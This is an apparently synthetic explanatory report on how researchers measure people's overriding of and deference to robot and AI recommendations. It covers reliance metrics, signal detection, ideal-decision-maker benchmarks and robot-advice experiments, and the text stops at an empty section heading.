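# Measuring how often people override or defer to robot and AI recommendations

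## What counts as overriding or deferring to a recommendation

Many robots and AI systems propose an action and leave the decision to a person. A diagnostic program suggests a reading of a scan, or a navigation app suggests a route, and the person may follow the suggestion, alter it or refuse it. Researchers in psychology, human-robot interaction and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) measure how often people do each, and whether they do so at the right moments. Their terms overlap and partly conflict, so it helps to define them with a single example.

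Suppose a home robot says its user's medicine is due at four o'clock, but the user remembers five. The robot's statement is a *recommendation*, meaning an action or answer that a robot or AI system proposes and that the person is free to reject. If the user takes the tablet at four, that is *adherence*, which means the action matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. The adherence is also *deference* if the user accepted the robot's time over their own, as about 68% of participants did in a similar dispute in *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), or if the user had never tried to recall the time. If the user heard and understood the robot but took the tablet at five anyway, that is an *override*.

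None of this settles who was right. That depends on the prescription, and it gives four possible outcomes.

| | The dose is due at four (robot correct) | The dose is due at five (robot wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| User takes it at four | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence, or *overreliance* |
| User takes it at five | *Detrimental override*, or *underreliance* | *Corrective override* |

*Appropriate reliance* means following recommendations when they are correct (correct adherence) and overriding them when they are wrong (corrective override). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, sorts every trial this way, and its results show why the override rate alone is not very informative. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%, so about two in three overrides rejected correct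 advice. But the AI was right in 75% of trials, which gave participants far more correct advice to reject. They overrode roughly 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart, though not well.

Researchers can call an override corrective or detrimental only when the question has a right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) deals with personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct choice. When there isn't one, researchers can still count overrides.

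A few more terms concern what the user knows and feels. *Interpretive transparency*, as a working definition, means that the user can work out what a recommendation is based on and how far to trust it now. The robot provides this if it adds that it took the time from a photograph of a pharmacy label dated last March. *Perceived respect* is the user's own report that the robot treated the time as the user's decision. *Reactance* is the resistance or anger people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose, and *sense of agency* is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects.

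### Agreement is not deference

People can act as a robot recommends without deferring to it. Suppose a robot tells four users to take a tablet at four o'clock, and all four do. The first already remembered the time as four. The second remembered it as five and switched. The third didn't try to remember and relied on the robot. The fourth was in the garden, didn't hear the robot, and took the tablet at four out of habit. A sensor in the pill box would record the same event for all of them, but only the user who switched and the user who relied on the robot deferred.

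In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 empirical studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that a high rate of agreement with an AI system does not show how its advice influenced anyone, because the person and the system may simply tend to reach the same answers. Eight of the studies nonetheless report an agreement rate, often alongside a count of decisions people changed after seeing the advice.

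To see whether a recommendation changes someone's mind, researchers usually record what the person thinks beforehand. In a *sequential protocol*, the user writes down an answer, hears the robot's recommendation, and then may revise the answer. In a *concurrent protocol*, the user hears the recommendation before deciding, so researchers can't observe a change of mind. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, twenty use a sequential protocol and four use a concurrent one, including some that use both.

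Sequential protocols record that a user moved from five to four, but not why. A user who went to the cupboard, read the label and found the robot right makes the same change as one who took the robot's word, so the study also has to record whether the user checked. These protocols also require every user to form a judgement, which prevents the kind of deference in which the user never forms one.

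A user who agreed with the recommendation from the outset has not deferred to it. However, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier evidence that people who agree with an AI system's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely.

### Rejecting, changing and stopping

Overrides come in degrees. The user who takes the tablet at five, the time they remember, rejects the recommendation outright, while a user who settles on half past four changes it. Both count as overrides here, but the second user has partly deferred by moving half an hour from the time they remember. A coding scheme with only "followed" and "rejected" doesn't record that partial deference. When the answer is a number, a researcher can record how far the person moved. For a travel plan or a paragraph of text, someone has to decide which edits are large enough to matter, and different decisions will produce different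 override rates from the same behaviour.

Stopping a robot is different from overriding its recommendation. An override depends on the user's judgement of a proposal. A stop interrupts a movement already under way, and what matters is whether the user reacts in time and the machine comes to rest safely. For example, a user may agree that a tablet is due at four but still press the stop button because the robot bringing it is about to run over the cat.

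A user's response is harder to classify when a robot announces that it will act at four o'clock unless the user objects. A silent user might agree or might not have heard the announcement, and researchers cannot tell which from a log of the robot's actions.

### Perceiving, understanding, choosing

The same difficulty arises for every recommendation, and *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* (Boos, Herzog and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to handle it. The model starts with a cue, which is any signal a robot gives a person, such as speech, a beep or a movement. The person may or may not perceive the cue, may or may not understand it as intended, and then acts in accordance with it or contrary to it. An action can count as a deliberate response only if the person both perceived and understood the cue. Boos and colleagues call deliberate accordance *compliance*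 and deliberate opposition *reactance*, and they treat every other match or mismatch as coincidence. The person must also have been free to refuse. If a robot kept the pill drawer locked until four, for example, waiting until then to take the pills would not count as compliance, because the person could not have taken them earlier.

A user who takes the tablet at five has not overridden the robot's recommendation if they did not know it had made one. They may not have perceived the cue because the television drowned it out, or they may have heard "four o'clock" and misunderstood it as the present time.

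Excluding reminders that the user did not hear or understand can greatly change the override rate. Suppose a robot gives 100 reminders to take medicine, and after 30 of them the user takes it at another time. If the user did not hear 12 of those 30 reminders and misunderstood 6, only 12 overrides remain. If all the other reminders were heard and understood, the override rate is 12 out of 82, or about 15%, rather than the 30% calculated from the raw log. The same correction applies to adherence, because people who took the tablet at the recommended time without hearing the robot did not defer to it.

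Distinguishing these cases is useful because they call for different fixes. For a cue that people miss, Boos and colleagues suggest adding another channel, such as a light alongside the sound, before making the original signal stronger. For a cue that people misread, they suggest an explanation. If people understand the request and still refuse, making it louder or more explicit is unlikely to help. A designer who counted all three cases as overrides might attribute a problem caused by a broken speaker to users' unwillingness to comply.

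In one worked example, a robot tries to go first through a narrow passage. The calculation assumes that 97% of people perceive the robot's intention and that everyone who perceives it understands it. Of those people, 24% give way when the robot's task is about as urgent as their own, and 73% when it is slightly more urgent. Multiplying these rates gives deliberate compliance in about 23% and 71% of all encounters, respectively. These figures illustrate the method and should not be taken as a finding about people. The perception data come from a laboratory experiment, the choices come from an online survey in which participants lost nothing by giving way, and the values for people who missed the cue were randomly generated.

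Applying the model outside the laboratory is harder. An observer can see what people do but has to ask them what they perceived and understood, so Boos and colleagues propose interviewing a sample and estimating the rates from it. These interviews may mislead because, as they note, people can walk around an obstacle and afterwards remember neither the obstacle nor the detour. They also propose that if a cue has no effect, about half of people should act in line with it by chance. This seems wrong for many tasks. For example, hardly anyone takes a tablet at exactly four o'clock by accident. It is sounder to compare how often people take the required action with and without the cue, an approach they borrow from Vashitz and colleagues' 2009 work on a clinical reminder system.

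This report does not follow the framework in using "reactance" for deliberate opposition. In psychology, where the term originated, reactance involves negative feeling, and Boos and colleagues acknowledge that their usage conflicts with this. A user who is certain that a tablet is due at five may calmly override a robot that recommends four, while another may resent the recommendation and still take the tablet at four. Here, "override" therefore means the act and "reactance" means the feeling, which researchers measure mainly with questionnaires.

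The other, more serious problem is that the model's probabilities don't reflect whether the cue was right, so complying with a malfunctioning robot raises the score exactly as much as complying with a sound one. The paper states that compliance should match the robot's capabilities, but checking this requires separate information about whether the recommendation was correct.

### Two research traditions

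Human factors researchers have long had terms for mismatches between what automation can do and how people use it. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) distinguished *misuse*, which is relying on automation too much or failing to monitor it, from *disuse*, which is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. Much of the research in this field grew out of aviation, where pilots supervise systems that act as well as advise.

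*Automation bias*, a term from the same tradition, is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction, as when the user takes the tablet at the wrong hour because the robot named it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when the robot stays silent and the user skips the dose. Only errors of commission bear on overriding, since a silent robot has made no recommendation. The word "reliance" has two meanings in this literature. In the research on warning systems that Boos and colleagues draw on, it means taking no action when no warning comes, whereas researchers on AI advice use it to mean acting on advice.

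The other tradition comes from the psychology of advice taking. Its standard set-up is the *judge-advisor system*, in which a "judge" receives an opinion from an advisor and makes the final decision. Studies of AI advice use an AI system as the advisor. The sequential protocol fits this set-up because the judge makes one judgement before the advice and another after it.

Related work on algorithms introduced the concept of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a human. The evidence for it is mixed, and some experiments find the opposite preference, which researchers call *algorithm appreciation*. Underreliance and algorithm aversion need different evidence. Showing underreliance requires knowing the correct answer, while showing algorithm aversion requires a comparison with a human advisor, because a user who ignores the robot's recommendation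 of four o'clock and would equally have ignored a nurse's is not averse to algorithms in particular. Similarly, overreliance is an outcome, and automation bias is one possible explanation for it. Another is that the user only faintly remembered the right time and the robot was usually correct.

### Trust, reliance and the single decision

*Trust* is an attitude, while *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* adopts a definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Trust and reliance often occur together, but people also accept advice from systems they have reservations about, and Raees and Papangelis note that someone may have to use a system they distrust. A person may also express high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

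People's self-reports can be a poor guide to their behaviour. In one aviation study, every pilot who received a false automated alert telling them to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would only have reduced its power to idle. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of decisions. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collect both subjective ratings and behavioural data, which is sensible as long as nobody treats a rise in the ratings as an improvement in reliance.

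Trust also tends to be a broad impression, while reliance varies from case to case. The research described here therefore works at *task level*, examining single decisions in a bounded task, such as whether to take this tablet at four or at five today. General attitudes to robots, or a family's relationship with one over several years, are a separate subject. This narrow focus has a drawback, as Raees and Papangelis find that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops over time. But an override is corrective or detrimental only with respect to a particular recommendation, so even a study that follows people for months has to start by scoring individual decisions.

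### Why the distinction matters in law

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these distinctions into design requirements. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, as consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias and to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. A separate point covers the power to halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. The article sets no test of whether overseers in fact reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones, which only measurement of the kind described here could show. The requirement does not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that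 Annex I covers. For robots that count as machinery, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

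## How overrides and deference are scored

Most measures of overriding and deference are ratios of the same few counts. Suppose a birdwatcher sorts 100 photographs into crows and ravens using a sequential protocol. An AI system recommends an answer for each photograph and is right on 75. Her first answer differs from the recommendation on 45 photographs, 30 where the AI is right and 15 where it is wrong. She switches to the AI's answer on 18 of the 30 and 6 of the 15. She always keeps her first answer when it matches the recommendation.

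| Her first answer | Recommendation | Photographs | She ends up following the AI | She overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |

There are only two species to choose from, so either she or the AI must be right whenever they disagree, and this determines the rest of the table. Her first answers are right on 45 + 15 = 60 photographs and her final answers on 45 + 18 + 9 = 72. The advice helped her, but she would have got 75 right by copying it every time.

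### Agreement and override rates

The *agreement fraction* is the number of final answers that match the recommendation, divided by the number of recommendations. For the birdwatcher it is 79 out of 100, or 79%. The *override rate* is the number of recommendations that a person knowingly acts against, divided by the same total. If she saw and understood every recommendation, her override rate is 21%, with 12 detrimental overrides and 9 corrective ones.

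Researchers can calculate both rates from a log of recommendations and final answers. However, on 55 of the 79 photographs where the birdwatcher agreed, she had chosen the same answer before seeing the recommendation, so she deferred on only the other 24.

How an override rate affects accuracy depends on which recommendations the person rejects. Each corrective override adds one right answer to the AI's total and each detrimental override removes one, so the birdwatcher's final score is 75 + 9 − 12 = 72. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out the range of accuracy that each override rate allows. With 21 overrides, she could have scored from 54% (all detrimental) to 96% (all corrective). If she had chosen the 21 at random, her expected score would have been 64.5%.

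People with the same accuracy can also behave very differently. Someone who overrides the AI three times, wrongly each time, scores 72%. So does someone who catches all 25 of its errors but also rejects 28 correct recommendations. A study that reported only accuracy would not distinguish between them. Nobody who overrides this AI 50 times or more can be more accurate than it is, because at most 25 of those overrides can be corrective.

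Schoeffer and colleagues propose a quality score that runs from 0, for the worst accuracy possible at a given override rate, to 1, for the best. When a person overrides no more often than the AI errs, the score is the share of overrides that are corrective, which for the birdwatcher is 9 out of 21, or 0.43. The score is not well suited to comparing studies that used different AI models, although they present it for that purpose. Someone overriding at random would average 0.25 with the birdwatcher's AI and only 0.10 with one that is right 90% of the time, so a lower score may simply reflect a better AI.

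### Switch fraction and weight of advice

The *switch fraction* is the number of times the person switched to the AI's recommendation, divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. The birdwatcher switched in 24 of her 45 initial disagreements, or 53%. The switch fraction measures deference much better than the agreement fraction because it leaves out cases where the person agreed with the AI from the start, but it gives her 18 helpful switches and 6 harmful ones the same weight.

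When answers are numbers, researchers can measure partial deference with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a user remembers a time as five o'clock, the robot says four, and the user settles on half past four. The user has moved 30 of a possible 60 minutes toward the robot's answer, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the user had ignored the robot and 1 if they had adopted its answer. In a two-option task, each disagreement can score only 0 or 1, so the average weight equals the fraction of disagreements in which the user switched to the robot's answer.

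An average weight of 0.5 is hard to interpret, because it could come from people who always move halfway to the advice or from people who adopt half of the recommendations and ignore the rest. The weight can also be misleadingly large when the first answer is close to the advice. A user who remembers 4:05, hears 4:00 and takes the tablet at 3:55 scores 2, although the whole change is ten minutes. If the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. A study has to state how it handles both cases. Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice does not depend on whether the advice was good.

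### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) accounts for correctness by dividing the initial disagreements into two groups, according to whether the person or the AI was right, and calculating a ratio for each.

*Relative AI reliance* = switches to correct advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right = 18/30 = 0.60

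*Relative self-reliance* = correct first answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong = 9/15 = 0.60

A person who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves. They also leave out cases where the person abandons a matching answer, which they regard as a matter of collaboration.

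The two ratios have to be read together, because someone who never switches gets a perfect 1 for self-reliance and 0 for AI reliance, and someone who always switches gets the reverse. If a person's switches are unrelated to whether the AI is right, the two ratios add up to about 1, however often the person switches. The birdwatcher's add up to 1.2, so she can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

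The same check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers selected the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Among participants who received the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%, which means they switched to correct advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time. They mostly kept their first answers and barely distinguished good advice from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

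A second group also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the classifier. They switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, a more promising gap. However, the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the change in relative self-reliance could easily have been due to chance.

The ratios also don't show how common each kind of disagreement is. The birdwatcher's final score is 45 + (30 × relative AI reliance) + (15 × relative self-reliance), so raising her AI reliance by 0.1 adds three right answers, twice as many as the same increase in self-reliance would. If the two ratios stayed equal, both would have to exceed two-thirds before she outperformed the AI. Schemmer and colleagues say that a person has achieved appropriate reliance only if the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.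 Neither the birdwatcher nor the participants in the hotel experiment met this standard. This report uses the term less strictly, applying it to single decisions.

Both ratios also leave out some cases of deference when a task has more than two options. Suppose some of the birds are rooks. The birdwatcher says a rook is a crow, the AI says it is a raven, and she switches to raven. She has deferred, but neither ratio includes the case because her first answer and the AI's were both wrong. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used tasks with more than two options.

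### Three ways to classify the same decision

Raees and Papangelis selected those 22 studies by screening 729 search results from 2018 onwards for experiments with an objective measure of appropriate reliance. The studies define appropriate reliance in three ways. Ten use the *traditional view*, which is based only on the recommendation and the final answer. Ten use the *appropriateness view* of Schemmer and colleagues, which also includes the first answer. Two use the *dominance view*, introduced by Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

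The table applies all three to the birdwatcher. The last two rows show patterns that don't occur in her case.

| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Photographs | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
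| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
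| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |

The 18 photographs on which she rightly changed her mind count as appropriate reliance in the traditional view and as beneficial over-reliance in the dominance view. The 10 photographs that she and the AI both got wrong count as over-reliance in the traditional view, even though the advice didn't change her answer, and are left out in the appropriateness view.

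These differences affect the published numbers. In the traditional view, the birdwatcher followed 16 of 25 wrong recommendations, an overreliance rate of 64%. In the appropriateness view, she gave up a right answer in 6 of the 15 cases where she could have done so, or 40%. A formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same 6 cases by all 45 disagreements, which gives 13%. Someone who saw these figures in three separate papers might conclude that the first AI system was far more misleading than the third, even though the behaviour was identical. Readers therefore need the denominator to interpret an overreliance rate. Results from the dominance view are also hard to compare with those from the appropriateness view, because the former are odds ratios and the latter are proportions, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains.

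The review's appendix misprints two formulas, so its formulas are worth checking against the original papers before reuse. It inverts the fraction for weight of advice, so a person who ignored the advice would score infinity. It also gives the same expression as the numerator and denominator of relative self-reliance, which would make everyone's score 1.

Raees and Papangelis call for researchers to standardise these measures, but find that most existing ones come from classification tasks with a fixed right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a large language model's output may be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. They give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains a security flaw. If the rest of the code works, "overreliance" fairly describes only how the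 programmer treated the flawed line. Scoring each line or claim separately would help, but someone would have to decide where one claim ends and the next begins.

### Overriding as signal detection

A person may override a lot of wrong advice because they are good at spotting it or because they often override advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Signal detection theory*, a standard method in psychology for studying how people tell a signal from noise, can separate these two explanations. Here the signal is a wrong recommendation, and the person reports it by overriding.

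The *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the person overrides, which for the birdwatcher is 9/25 = 0.36. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct recommendations that the person overrides, 12/75 = 0.16. The theory assumes that every recommendation strikes the person as more or less suspicious, and that they override when the suspicion passes some threshold. Wrong recommendations seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, two numbers describe the person's behaviour:

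d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = −0.358 − (−0.994) = 0.64

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (−0.358 − 0.994) = 0.68

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups. It is zero for someone who can't tell good advice from bad. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. It is positive for someone who is reluctant to override and negative for someone who overrides readily.

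The table shows what would happen if the birdwatcher kept the same sensitivity and changed only her criterion.

| Criterion | Wrong advice she overrides | Correct advice she overrides | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no leaning either way) | 62% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.68 (her actual criterion) | 36% | 16% | 72% |
| 1.73 (the most accurate) | 8% | 2% | 75.5% |

If she had no leaning either way, she would get about ten fewer answers right, because the AI is usually right and most of her extra overrides would reject correct advice. Her reluctance to override is therefore sensible, and more of it would raise her score, but only to 75.5% at most, which is half a photograph better than copying the AI. To do much better, she would have to get better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

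This matters for judging any attempt to improve people's reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right three times out of four, adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave its advice in separate parts. This result fits a shift in criterion better than a gain in sensitivity. With explanations, participants accepted somewhat more advice, most of which was right. They overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without explanations, and the effect of explanations on adherence did not measurably differ between correct and wrong advice.

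Sensitivity reflects what someone knows about the task as well as how well they evaluate advice. If the birdwatcher had never looked at the recommendations, her first answers would still have differed from 15 of the 25 wrong ones and 30 of the 75 correct ones, for a d′ of 0.51. Researchers who have recorded first answers can restrict the analysis to cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. The hit rate then equals relative self-reliance, 0.60, and the false-alarm rate equals one minus relative AI reliance, 0.40. Her d′ on those 45 photographs is again 0.51, but her criterion is zero, so her apparent reluctance to override came entirely from photographs on which she already agreed with the AI.

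The formulas also give no usable score when a hit rate or false-alarm rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This can easily happen if each participant sees only a few wrong recommendations.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Signal detection measures how well someone sorted the advice, but not how well anyone could have sorted it. If nothing in the photographs reveals when the AI is wrong, it would be unfair to blame the birdwatcher for failing to notice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information. This decision-maker sees each case, the person's first answer and the recommendation, knows how often each answer is right in similar cases, and picks the one more likely to be right.

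The comparison uses four scores. The *baseline* is the score from always following either the birdwatcher or the AI, whichever is better overall. Here that is the AI, which scores 75. The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the photographs contained enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark would be 90, since the ideal decision-maker would fail only on the 10 photographs where both answers are wrong. For the third score, Guo and colleagues calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to switch exactly as often as the birdwatcher did. It would use all 24 switches on photographs where only the AI is right, miss the other 6 such photographs, and score 84. The fourth score is the birdwatcher's actual 72.

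The gap between 90 and 72 has two parts. She lost six points by switching too seldom (*reliance loss*), because the ideal decision-maker would have switched on 30 of the 45 disagreements and she switched on 24. She lost the other twelve by switching on the wrong photographs (*discrimination loss*). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 15 points between the baseline and the benchmark, which gives 0.40 and 0.80. The two add up to more than 1 because she scored below the baseline.

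Measuring loss in points shows whether departing from the "correct" switch fraction lowered a person's score, which comparing switch fractions does not. If a person and an AI are equally poor at a task and no clue shows which of them is right, every switch fraction leads to about the same score, so a person who departs from the "correct" one loses few or no points.

The result depends heavily on how much information the researcher assumes was available. Suppose the only useful clue is whether a photograph is blurred. Of the 45 disagreements, 24 involve clear photographs, where the AI is right 21 times, and 21 involve blurred ones, where the birdwatcher is right 12 times. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the clear photographs and the birdwatcher on the blurred ones, scoring 45 + 21 + 12 = 78. It would switch 24 times, as she did. Her reliance loss would therefore be zero, whereas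 under the more generous assumption she relied on the AI too little. The whole six-point shortfall would come from poor discrimination.

Guo and colleagues handle this problem with two estimates. They get the higher one by treating every observation as unique, so the ideal decision-maker is never uncertain. For the lower one, they group similar cases and test the grouping on held-out data. Their main results use the higher estimate, and they report that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

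Guo and colleagues apply their method to earlier experiments, including a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve people's scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues find that people did follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions rather than from following it too often. If that is right, lowering people's general trust in the AI would have achieved little, and they needed help identifying the questions it was likely to get wrong.

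The benchmark can also show that a task was unsuitable from the start. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers. People working with that AI therefore had little chance of outperforming it, whatever the interface showed them.

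Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It assumes that the person ends up with either their own first answer or the AI's, so it doesn't fit a user who settles on a third answer. The two losses are hard to treat separately in practice, since a change meant to reduce one will probably affect the other.

### Sequential and concurrent protocols

Several of these measures require an unaided first answer. If the birdwatcher had worked under a concurrent protocol and given the same final answers, a researcher could not have calculated her switch fraction, relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance, or discovered that 55 of her 79 agreements involved no deference. The ideal decision-maker of Guo and colleagues also requires her unaided answers. The researcher could still have calculated her agreement fraction, her override rate, the split between corrective and detrimental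 overrides, her final accuracy, and her d′ and criterion over all 100 photographs.

This is a strong argument for sequential protocols, but asking for a first answer may change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer concurrent protocols because people in many real settings see the recommendation before making any decision of their own, and because people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it. A sequential study could therefore overstate how often people override an AI in everyday use.

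Fogliato and colleagues compared the two protocols in a 2021 online experiment. Participants read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would be re-arrested, with the help of an algorithmic risk assessment. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that participants who had answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without making people any better at recognising when the algorithm was wrong. However, the baseline differed slightly between the two groups, so they are not perfectly comparable.

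First answers are also not always independent of the AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients before and after seeing advice from AI models, one of which had been trained on data with too many cases of one disease. The researchers realised that advice about earlier patients could influence first answers about later ones, so they included the order of the cases in their analysis. If people gradually start to answer as the AI does, their first answers will differ from its advice less often, and the switch fraction will miss this influence because it counts only changes made after each recommendation appears.

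To prevent this, researchers can have people work through every case alone before seeing any advice, then go through the same cases again with the AI. Guo and colleagues use this arrangement to illustrate their method. It keeps the first answers free of the AI's influence, but it doubles the work, and participants may remember their first answers. Another approach does not ask for first answers. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model to infer how much people relied on an AI under a concurrent protocol, then tested its predictions in experiments where people identified animals and vehicles in everyday images. The resulting estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

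## Experiments with robots that advise or direct people

In most experiments with robots, a participant hears one request and either does as the robot asks or doesn't, which gives far less data than the birdwatcher's 100 photographs. Researchers rarely know what that person would have done without the robot, so they can't calculate a switch fraction or a d′. Instead they report the share of people who did as the robot asked, usually called the compliance rate, which measures adherence rather than deference as this report uses those terms.

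Many of these robots also ask for things that have no correct answer, such as going first into a lift, so researchers can count refusals but can't score them as right or wrong.

### Good and bad suggestions

A few experiments use robots whose suggestions can be right or wrong. In *A Tale of Two Suggestions* (2020), Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova asked 200 people online to act as remote operators for a robot that had run into trouble. The robot, which had wheels and an arm, was supposed to carry a cup from a kitchen counter to a couch. Depending on the trial, the cup was somewhere else, a jug was hiding it, the robot had mixed up its locations, or several things had gone wrong at once. Participants picked one of 17 actions at a time, watched the result, and had up to 20 actions to finish the task. The researchers told them they were guiding the robot, but the interface was playing clips from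 a set of 285 recordings.

Ten groups of 20 people took part. One group had no help. The others saw three suggested actions, three suggested diagnoses of the fault, or both, and the suggestions were nominally right 80%, 90% or 100% of the time.

Suggested actions made people considerably more likely to finish, while diagnoses on their own made no clear difference. Everyone given flawless action suggestions succeeded, compared with 60% of those given only diagnoses that were 90% accurate. Even with flawless suggestions, the typical participant took the best available action on only 76% of steps, although it was always the top suggestion.

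Participants accepted suggested diagnoses more often when the diagnoses were more accurate, with group medians between 66% and 88%. For suggested actions, the medians ranged from 55% to 76% and did not vary reliably with accuracy. Both results are weak evidence about deference because the protocol was concurrent, meaning participants saw each suggestion while making their decision and might have made the same choice without it. The acceptance rates also combine right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how often people followed the wrong ones.

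People were least likely to finish when the suggestions were 90% accurate. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that these participants came to trust the system too much, but the timing of the errors makes this doubtful. In the 90% groups, the suggestions were wrong at the second and twelfth actions. In the 80% groups, they were also wrong at the fifth and fifteenth. Three of the four faults could be fixed in three or four actions, so anyone who fixed those efficiently saw only the error at the second action, whichever group they were in.

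Banerjee and colleagues recommend showing diagnoses alongside actions, because diagnoses seemed to protect people from bad action suggestions. This is plausible, since someone who knows that a jug is blocking the view can tell that driving to another room won't help. But their statistical model left out the interaction between the type of suggestion and its accuracy, so they never tested the idea directly. The diagnoses and actions were also always wrong at the same moments, so people never saw a correct diagnosis with a wrong action, which is when a diagnosis would have been most useful.

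These participants were mostly novices with robots. Gombolay and colleagues had earlier studied experts. In their 2016 experiment, a robot suggested to nurses and doctors how to assign patients and staff on a simulated labour ward. Some suggestions were deliberately poor, and the participants mostly accepted the good ones and rejected the poor ones. They already knew how to run a ward, so they could check the suggestions against their own knowledge.

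In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) reverse the usual order and let the person act first. In their computer game, a player steers a robot across a frozen lake with hidden slippery squares. The robot can carry out the player's move, block it, or make a different move, and the player can then accept or oppose the intervention. As in a sequential protocol, the game records the player's own choice before the robot intervenes, but nobody has to ask for it. Both the player and the robot sometimes mistake safe squares for slippery ones and vice versa, so opposing the robot can be right or wrong.

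Natarajan and colleagues tested a robot that estimates how likely each player in a team game is to go along with it and uses the estimate to decide when to step in. They report that this approach improved the team's performance, the players' trust and their willingness to comply in two experiments, with 30 and 28 people.

### Following a robot that has already gone wrong

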